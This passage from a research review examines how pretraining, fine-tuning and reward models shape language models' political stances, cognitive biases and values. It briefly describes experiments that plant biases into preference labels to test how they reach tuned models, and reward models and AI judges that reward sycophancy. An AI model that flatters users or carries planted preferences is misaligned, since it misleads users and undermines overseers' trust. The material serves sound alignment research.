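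In preference optimisation, the starting point does matter. The model earns a reward r for each answer and pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL.

Here b is the penalty weight. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. The ideal tuned model gives each answer the probability

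new probability = starting probability × exp(r / b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If supporting and opposing answers earn equal rewards, both probabilities grow by the same factor, and the model stays at 80 percent support and 20 percent opposition. If opposing answers earn b more, their weight becomes 0.2 × e = 0.54, while supporting answers keep a weight of 0.8. Dividing by the total of 1.34 gives 60 percent support and 40 percent opposition, so the model still favors its old side.

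The shift stops at the 60/40 mixture because going further would add more penalty than reward. If supporting answers get a reward of 0 and the model always opposes the policy, it gets a reward of 1b but a penalty of b × ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61b, a net loss of 0.61b. Leaving its answers unchanged would give it 0.2b, and the 60/40 mixture gives it about 0.3b after the penalty.

| Extra reward for opposing answers | Support | Oppose |
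|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1b | 60% | 40% |
| 1.39b | 50% | 50% |
| 2b | 35% | 65% |
| 4b | 7% | 93% |

An 80 percent majority flips only when exp(extra reward / b) exceeds 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which requires an extra reward above b ln 4, or about 1.39b. A 99 percent majority would require about 4.6b. An answer that starts with zero probability would stay at zero whatever its reward.

Whether an extra reward of 1b is large depends on b. Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If annotators choose the opposing answer 73 percent of the time, d is 1. When b is 0.1, that is an extra reward of 10b, which is enough to make nearly all the model's answers oppose the policy. The penalty therefore preserves a leaning when annotators' choices are unrelated to it,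 but does little to preserve it when they consistently prefer the other side.

### Following values through training

Bhatia and colleagues measured the models' stances repeatedly during both stages. They started from four base models: Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 at 4 and 8 billion. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project.

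Each saved version of a model answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93 percent of 25,000 answers, so the results don't depend much on which model labelled them.

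The researchers describe each change with two numbers. *Drift magnitude* is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. If neutral answers rise from 30 to 68 percent, the magnitude is 0.38. *Drift time* is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means nearly all the change happened in the first tenth of the stage.

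### Fine-tuning on WildChat and Alpaca

For supervised fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues compared two public datasets. They used about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a ChatGPT model. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples, which an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. The table gives the drift magnitudes for the smaller Llama model.

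| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −0.12 | 0.38 | −0.26 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Abortion | −0.30 | 0.73 | −0.43 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Climate action | −0.03 | 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.17 | 0.48 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Training on WildChat made all four models more neutral on all 11 topics. Training on Alpaca made the smaller Llama model more supportive on most of them, though not on the death penalty. Asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free under any circumstances, the base model wrote that it should be legal and free in the first three months and illegal after that. The WildChat version replied that it had no personal opinions and described both sides, while the Alpaca version said yes.

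These changes match the example answers. Of the WildChat conversations closest to the test questions, 63 percent were neutral, probably because the ChatGPT model that wrote the answers tended to avoid taking sides. Of the closest Alpaca examples, 62 percent were supportive.

The WildChat changes also came very early. The drift time for neutral answers was 0.09 on every topic in every model. This seems to match the first saved checkpoint, after 500 training steps (64,000 examples), so the change may have happened even sooner.

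Alpaca's effect was much weaker. In the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, answers on immigration stayed much the same after training on Alpaca, with no stance changing by more than 0.06. The two datasets differ in both size and content, so the weaker effect could be due to either.

The labels are also less clear on some topics than others. After training on Alpaca, the smaller Llama model's support for "racism" apparently rose by 0.13, probably because GPT-4o sometimes counted an answer as supportive when it agreed that racism is a serious problem.

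### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference optimisation to the fine-tuned models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic RLHF method, with the KL penalty described above. DPO trains the model towards the same ideal as the formula, with a setting called β in place of b, but needs no separate reward model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) doesn't use the starting model. It trains the model until the average log probability per token is higher for the preferred answer than for the other answer by a set margin. The formula doesn't apply to SimPO because SimPO has no KL penalty.

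The first round of training used two popular public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs from each. The table shows how much support changed when the researchers trained the neutral WildChat version of the smaller Llama model on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate action | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

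The researchers describe this as little or no drift and conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values. That is true compared with fine-tuning on WildChat, which changed neutral answers on abortion by 0.73. But SimPO, a preference optimisation method, raised support for climate action by 0.27, while fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised it by only 0.10. Preference optimisation can therefore matter as much as supervised fine-tuning when the fine-tuning data have a weak effect. *RoleConflictBench* also found that OLMo 2's values kept changing after supervised fine-tuning.

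Bhatia and colleagues explain the small changes by the *value gap*, which is how far the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset differ in the values they express. They measured it as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. If the preferred answer has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for support, neutral and oppose, and the rejected answer has 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ≈ 0.14. If one answer fully supports a position and the other fully opposes it, the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41.

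In both public datasets, most pairs had a distance close to zero, meaning that annotators were mostly choosing between answers that took the same side but differed in style or tone. In the formula, this corresponds to equal rewards for support and opposition, which leave the starting proportions unchanged.

However, a histogram of distances doesn't show whether the differences consistently favour one side or mostly cancel out. If the preferred answer in each of 10,000 pairs were slightly more supportive, the combined effect could be large. Support rose in all nine cells of the table, which suggests that UltraFeedback's preferences did lean slightly towards supportive answers, although support could also have risen for some other reason, such as annotators favouring direct answers.

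The result may not carry over to commercial assistants. A company that tells its annotators how to judge political answers creates a value gap on purpose, even if it aims for neutrality. A reward model can also have leanings that the preference pairs don't contain.

### Widening the value gap

To test whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two public datasets and had Qwen2.5 72B write two answers to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained one set of models with the supporting answer marked as preferred and another set with the labels reversed.

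The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the smaller Llama model, again starting from its WildChat version. The first number in each cell is for training towards support, and the second for training towards opposition.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.15 / 0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.43 / 0.00 |
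| Climate action | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.24 / 0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.81 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

DPO could clearly override the neutrality that fine-tuning on WildChat had produced. PPO changed little in either direction, and SimPO mostly strengthened support.

The paper's main text reports the 0.46 change on immigration as a rise in support, but the full results show a rise in opposition, which was the aim of the training. Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance that was rare after fine-tuning. The immigration result fits that conclusion, but opposition rose by more than 0.5 on five of the 11 topics, and by 0.90 on abortion.

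Their conclusion fits Qwen better. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to support immigration raised support by 0.56, while training it to oppose immigration raised opposition by only 0.16. Training the same model to oppose climate action lowered support by 0.37, but most of that shifted to neutral answers, and opposition rose by only 0.08.

The model's general knowledge hardly changed when its stances did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the smaller Llama model scored 54 percent after training on WildChat and about 55 percent after DPO in either direction. This is consistent with Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

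### Why the three methods differ

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and they found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they set its weight to only 0.05. By the formula, a model with 80 percent support would flip once opposing answers earned an extra 0.05 × 1.39 = 0.07 in reward. A reward model would learn a difference that small if annotators chose the opposing answer just 52 percent of the time, and in this dataset the opposing answer was always the preferred one. The PPO training must therefore have ended far from the ideal result.

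One likely reason is that PPO can only reward answers the model writes. A WildChat model that nearly always gives a neutral answer seldom writes an opposing one, so the reward model has few to score. DPO doesn't have this problem, because its training pairs supply the opposing answers.

The results from Alpaca models, which take sides more often, fit this explanation. PPO raised their opposition by 0.16 to 0.54, depending on the topic, and by more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. So PPO doesn't always preserve the values from supervised fine-tuning. These numbers should be treated with some caution, because the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the smaller Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, and one set is probably a copying error.

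The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, may also help explain why the methods differed. Bhatia and colleagues followed common recommendations for each method, so DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. SimPO has no KL penalty, yet it changed the WildChat models much less than DPO did. The researchers suspected that SimPO's target margin limited its effect, but varying the margin made little difference. Running all three methods at several learning rates would show how much of the difference comes from the algorithms.

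The effect of β in DPO is also unclear. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The formula implies the reverse, since dividing a reward by a smaller number increases its effect. Their PPO results match the formula. Developers therefore can't rely on a low β to preserve a model's values.

### Swapping the instruction data

A different experiment points to pretraining as the main influence. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases, which are consistent departures from rational judgement. An example is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

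Earlier work had suggested that post-training causes such biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning and human feedback mostly increased them. One of its tests was the certainty effect, in which people choose a guaranteed $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, base GPT-3 scored 0.00 and two tuned successors scored 0.24 and 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after tuning.

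These increases may partly reflect a difference in testing. The researchers scored base models by the likelihood of each permitted answer, but tuned models by their written answers. The Mistral base model's score also rose to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated choices as examples of the format, so it seems to have had the bias before tuning. The other base models' scores stayed low with such examples.

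The 2025 experiment can separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the instruction data. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language-processing tasks. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine chance details of training such as the order of the examples.

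They then measured 32 biases in each model by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and a slightly altered one. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The altered prompt first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 percent. If biases come from the instruction data, models that share a dataset should have similar scores, but if they come from pretraining, models that share a base should. The average scores for three of the biases show both patterns.

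| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) depend on the base model, and swapping the instruction data hardly changes them. Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) depends on the instruction data.

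To compare the models on all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the models. A single model's silhouette score is (o − w) divided by the larger of o and w, where w is its average distance to the other models in its group and o is its average distance to the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when models are about as close to the other group as to their own.

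| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Grouping by base model worked best, and grouping by instruction data was not significantly better than chance. An algorithm that looked for two groups without labels scored no higher than 0.104. The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning only adjusts them.

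### How strong is the evidence for pretraining?

A score of 0.104 out of 1 means that the groups overlap a great deal. Models with the same base were only about 11 percent closer together than models with different bases. Using the 200 separate scenarios for each bias instead of their average gave a score of 0.066 for base models and 0.034 for instruction data, both statistically significant. So the instruction data also had a detectable effect, about half as strong as the base model's by this measure.

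Some of the overlap is due to chance variation in training. OLMo's score for negativity bias after Tulu-2 was −0.03, −0.68 or 0.10, depending only on the seed. Averaging over three seeds helps, but the correlation between these averages and the scores of the developers' own tuned versions was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers also used LoRA to save computing power, and full fine-tuning might have changed the models more. The original Flan-T5, for example, scored 0.44 on the framing effect, compared with 0.11 in the table.

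To check their result without LoRA, Itzhak and colleagues examined six fully fine-tuned models that other groups had built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data, the same pattern as before. But with only six models, a random division into two groups of three would match the division by base model one time in ten.

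It is also unclear which feature of the base model matters. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so even if a bias comes from the base model, the text may not have caused it. Both models also had almost no measurable bias on the reported tests before instruction tuning. The researchers explain this by suggesting that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. That is plausible, but it would mean that the bias in the finished model needed both stages.

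### Can both findings be right?

Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers quickly change a model's stances, while Itzhak and colleagues found that changing the examples leaves most biases unchanged. The most natural explanation for both results is that fine-tuning overwrites what its examples cover. WildChat contains many conversations about contested questions, and in most of them the assistant stays neutral, which the model can copy directly. An instruction dataset is much less likely to contain the same medical choice framed in different ways with answers that treat the versions alike, so the base model's sensitivity to framing remains.

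This reading is plausible given the objectives described earlier, because supervised fine-tuning removes the starting model's influence only on the kinds of prompts that resemble its examples, and preference optimisation leaves a tendency in place if the rewards don't depend on it. The reading also fits talkie, which kept dated moral opinions after training in which it was scored on how well it followed instructions, and the models that kept their dialect prejudice after being trained to speak respectfully about race.

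However, neither study tested this interpretation. Itzhak and colleagues didn't count how many examples in Tulu-2 or Flan relate to each of the 32 biases, and some of Flan's tasks may well involve the kind of logic that belief bias distorts. Loss aversion varied with the instruction data, although there is no obvious reason why either dataset would teach it.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects that its examples barely mention. A model that learns from WildChat to say it has no personal opinions can give that reply to almost any contested question. The effect may depend on whether a general habit from the examples applies to a prompt, rather than on whether the examples cover its subject. A habit of neutrality would affect the answer to a direct question about immigration, but not a choice between two treatments, which the model has no reason to treat as controversial.

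Part of the conflict may also arise because the studies measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far each model moved, whereas Itzhak and colleagues measured which models ended up alike. Suppose one base model supports a policy 70 percent of the time and another 40 percent. Fine-tuning on one dataset lowers these figures to 35 and 15 percent, and fine-tuning on another lowers them to 38 and 18 percent. All four fine-tuned models have changed a lot, but they still group by base model. They can group by dataset only if the datasets differ enough in what they teach, as WildChat and Alpaca do about neutrality.

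Researchers could check this part without training new models. Bhatia and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models, each fine-tuned on WildChat and on Alpaca, already form the kind of grid that Itzhak and colleagues used. Calculating silhouette scores from their stances would show whether political answers group by instruction data while cognitive biases group by base model. Testing the role of the examples would take one more round of fine-tuning, on a copy of WildChat without the conversations about contested questions. If the model still became neutral on abortion, the cause would be a general habit. If it kept the base model's stance, that would be good evidence that a leaning lasts when the examples don't cover it.

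## Do reward models carry values over from pretraining?

Preference optimisation changes a model's leaning when answers that lean the other way receive enough extra reward, so it matters which answers the reward favours. Developers train a reward model to represent the preferences of the people who compared the answers, but they build it from a language model that may already have leanings.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and giving it a final layer that outputs one number, the reward, instead of probabilities for the next token (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*). Before training on the preference pairs, the rest of the reward model is the same as in the language model. The reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, began as a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters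 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Pretraining can therefore affect an assistant twice, through the model that developers tune and through the reward they tune it with. Suppose a model favours restricting immigration in 60 percent of its answers, and the annotators' choices have nothing to do with immigration. If the reward model scored both sides equally, the assistant would stay at 60 percent. But if the reward model inherited a preference for restriction, and gave those answers an extra reward equal to the weight of the KL penalty, the odds of an answer favouring restriction would rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e, or about 4.1. A model tuned to the optimum would then favour restriction about 80 percent of the time.

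Developers also have a practical reason to build the reward model and the assistant from the same model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same assistant with PPO. Reward models built from a different model than the assistant often failed to improve it, even if they did well on the benchmark. A mismatch between two post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 was enough to cause this. If developers avoid such mismatches, the reward model and the assistant will share their pretraining text. The leanings of a single base model can also spread to many reward models. Ahrabian and colleagues report that in December 2024, about half of the top 30 reward models on the public leaderboard RewardBench were built on a Llama 3 model.

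### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model scores answers rather than writing them, so researchers have to infer its preferences from its scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

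Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, however, the base model explained little about which ones ranked tokens similarly once the analysis included their RewardBench rankings (p < 0.10).

Other results in the 2025 study hint that pretraining influences reward models. The models tended to give common words higher scores, even after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. They also agreed with one another more than with people. When they ranked thousands of things and ideas that visitors to a website had voted on, the average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the voters. The models could also agree with one another because they were trained on similar preference data.

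Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the role of the base model more directly. They studied ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They wrote 27 prompts asking for the best thing and 27 asking for the worst, and used the models to score words from a psychologists' dictionary as responses. The dictionary's *agency* words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, and its *communion* words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

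On prompts for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on prompts for the worst thing. This suggests that word familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference, since a familiar word should score well on both prompts.

The averages for the two families were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Llama result would, about 61 percent of the time, rank agency words higher than a randomly chosen Gemma result would. The Llama reward models preferred agency words only in comparison with the Gemma ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma reward models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

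A second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, gave less clear results. On the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. These results don't place either family on the left or the right, because American conservatives tend to stress authority, loyalty and sanctity, and Llama favoured only the first of these while Gemma favoured the other two.

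The ten reward models differ in size as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion, so size could explain part of the gap.

### Tracing the preference back

If the reward models inherited their preferences, the language models they came from should have them too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. Both the instruction-tuned and base versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts. The base-version result is the best evidence that the difference existed before post-training, but it depends on how the models ranked words the researchers chose, which a base model might rarely give as answers.

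The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned models by treating the difference between them as a reward. Rearranging the KL-penalty formula gives the reward that would turn a first model into a second:

implicit reward = b × ln(second model's probability / first model's probability) + constant.

Here b is the penalty weight, and the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, the formula shows which words a reward model would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody made one from the other, so this only describes how they differ.

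The raw ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. The following example uses invented probabilities.

| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Log of the ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| A stray code symbol | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000001 | 6.91 | almost 0 |

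To check that the weighted score could detect a known change, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten authority words, such as "duty" and "obedience". When the prompt used the training format, those words had the ten highest scores.

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, at 0.504, and "Love" scored second-lowest, at −0.386, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

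The rest of the list fits the pattern less well. "Friend", presumably the start of "Friendship", was sixth on Llama's side, although friendship is a communion value. Because the models were instruction-tuned, the scores also include any differences that Meta's and Google's post-training introduced.

### How much preference data removes the difference?

To rule out differences in training data and method, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The pairs came from Skywork, which has about 77,000, and from samples of different sizes from Unified Feedback. They saved the reward models every 1,000 steps and scored the agency and communion words again.

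With Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. By then, the Gemma reward model had raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama reward model had raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy".

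| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma, Skywork | 77,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Roughly closed |
| Qwen and Llama, Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Remained |
| Published Llama and Gemma pair | More than 630,000 | Remained |

Removing the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models therefore took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and the source of the data mattered little. The reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did. With Skywork data, its gap from the others didn't narrow and may have widened.

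The two published reward models are weaker evidence than one would expect from training on 630,000 comparisons. Their developers added a training term that preserves each original language model's ability to generate text, and this may also have preserved its leanings. Ordinary training on the same comparisons, without that term, might have closed the gap between the two reward models.

The figure of 100,000 pairs comes from two small models, one prompt and two word lists, so it isn't a general threshold either. It also applies to general-purpose preference pairs, most of which probably have little to do with freedom or family. Far fewer pairs might be enough if they were written to contrast agency with communion. Bhatia and colleagues needed fewer than 10,000 pairs of opposed answers to change political stances with DPO. But training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF alone, with about 61,000 pairs,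 could leave much of an inherited preference in place.

A difference averaged over a word list also may not describe the answers a reward model scores highest. This matters because preference optimisation pushes an assistant towards high-scoring answers. Among the reward models trained on Skywork, the Llama model's five highest-scoring tokens included both "LOVE" and ".SUCCESS", while the Gemma model's included "Wonder" and "Possibility".

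The experiments also can't show which part of pretraining is responsible. They began with instruction-tuned models, and the pretraining data of Llama and Gemma isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether Llama's contains more praise of freedom. The two families also differ in design. Reward models built from talkie and its modern twin, which share an architecture, could separate the effect of the text from that of the design.

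### Political leanings in reward models

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models for party-political leanings. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, and compared the models' scores. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The largest model had the strongest lean, but the models also differed in their training data.

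Annotators' politics could explain that result, so the researchers also trained reward models without human preference data. They trained three sizes of the Pythia base model on each of four sets of true and false answers, covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. The reward models leaned left in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean usually grew with model size.

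The lean varied by topic. The table gives the estimated reward for right-leaning statements minus that for left-leaning ones, calculated by adding the paper's adjustment for each topic to the overall lean. The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs are comparable.

| Topic | Public reward models | Trained only on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
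| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | 0.15 |
| Taxation | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the truthfulness datasets, but this made up at most about 2 percent of any dataset, and the lean appeared even after they had removed it. The second was that false answers and right-leaning statements shared superficial features, such as words like "not", which they checked by training a simple model that looks only at sequences of three words. Such features could explain the result for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets. The paper does not settle where the lean comes from.

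Pretraining is a plausible source of the reward models' left lean. The political text in the Pile, Pythia's training data, leans left. But the Pythia base model slightly favoured restricting migration in Ceron and colleagues' test, while the reward models built on it preferred left-leaning statements about immigration. The test statements may also have contributed. On climate change, a left-leaning statement may be closer to the scientific consensus, which a reward model trained on facts should prefer. That explanation works less well for labour unions. Repeating the experiment with base models whose politics differ would show whether the lean follows the base model.

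*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted seven reward models' scores for the possible answers to opinion polls into probabilities, then compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The reward models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme ideologies less well. Both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the choice of models can't fully explain why their results differ. The different test may explain some of it. As in other comparisons of whole sets of answers, a reward model that scored all the options about equally would seem close to any group with divided opinions, even if it still gave left-leaning statements slightly higher scores.

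### Honesty and kindness in tuned models

An inherited preference matters most if it affects what an assistant says. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this in the tuned models themselves. In one scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the model chooses among eight replies, such as "not amazing".

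The researchers interpreted the choices with a theory of polite speech, in which people pick the reply with the highest total value:

value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression.

Information is how well the reply conveys the true rating, and kindness is how good it makes the listener feel. Impression is how well the reply makes the speaker seem to balance the two in a chosen way. The researchers estimated the weights from each model's replies.

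The experiment covered eight combinations of instruction-tuned model (Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B), preference dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and training method (DPO or PPO). The weights the models placed on different values changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on kindness. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout, and the two models' overall profiles remained different.

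Murthy and colleagues' result resembles the pattern in Christian and colleagues' training runs, but the cause is different. Every PPO run in Murthy and colleagues' experiment used the same reward model, so Qwen and Llama differed because of their starting points, not because of what their reward models had inherited. PPO also brought all four combinations to about the same balance between appearing honest and appearing kind (0.7, where 1 is fully honest). Under DPO, Qwen moved close to 1 while Llama stayed lower. The shared reward model may therefore have erased one of the differences between the base models. The study also started with instruction-tuned models, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the developers' earlier post-training.

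### Do preferred words affect what an assistant does?

Christian and colleagues argue that their results have consequences for assistants, but they didn't train any assistants with their reward models. A word's score is a poor guide to how often a tuned model will use it. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues found that when tuned models were asked the same one-word question, they gave much of their probability to common openings such as "The" and "A". One Gemma reward model gave a very high score to "sonder", an invented word for realising that strangers have lives as complex as one's own, but an assistant that almost never uses the word before tuning may still seldom use it afterwards.

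In longer answers, other features also affect the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and towards the writing styles of particular models. In career advice several paragraphs long, these biases could easily affect the score more than whether the answer stresses freedom or family.

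There is good evidence that a reward model's bias can reach an assistant's decisions. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on the answers that the reward models scored highest. The more biased the labels, the more often the resulting model recommended jobs that fit the stereotype. It also recommended films along gender lines, although the fine-tuning had covered only jobs.

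That bias came from the labels and concerned the very decision the researchers tested, so it was more likely to reach the assistant than a mild preference from pretraining. Weaker preferences can fade between the reward model and the tuned model. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, planted a preference for an unusual stylistic pattern in the preference data. The reward models strongly favoured the pattern, by 0.48 and 0.53 on two tasks, but its log probability in the tuned models rose by only 0.08 and 0.12. They describe this as 17 to 23 percent of the preference getting through, though the percentage compares two different units. Similarly, the Starling chat model showed little sign of its reward model's pro-American ranking of countries.

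The experiment that would test whether the preference for agency or communion words extends to advice has not yet been run, though it would take fairly little compute. One assistant model could write 16 answers to a question such as whether to take a job abroad or stay near elderly parents. A Llama reward model and a Gemma reward model, trained on identical preference pairs, would each choose the best answer. If the Llama model more often chose answers that stress independence, the word preference would extend to advice. Fine-tuning two copies of the assistant, one on each reward model's choices, would then show whether the preference affects what users read. This design also avoids PPO's problems with mismatched reward models.

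When an AI judge replaces human annotators, the underlying model still influences the rankings. Gaebler and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B rank answers by the same written principles, which discourage sycophancy, and estimated what each model's rankings rewarded. Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, Qwen's were close to neutral and GPT-OSS's penalised it. Each model ranked its own set of answers, which may account for some of the difference, and all three had already been through post-training, so these preferences may not have come from pretraining.

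## Can developers remove a political slant or choose a new one?

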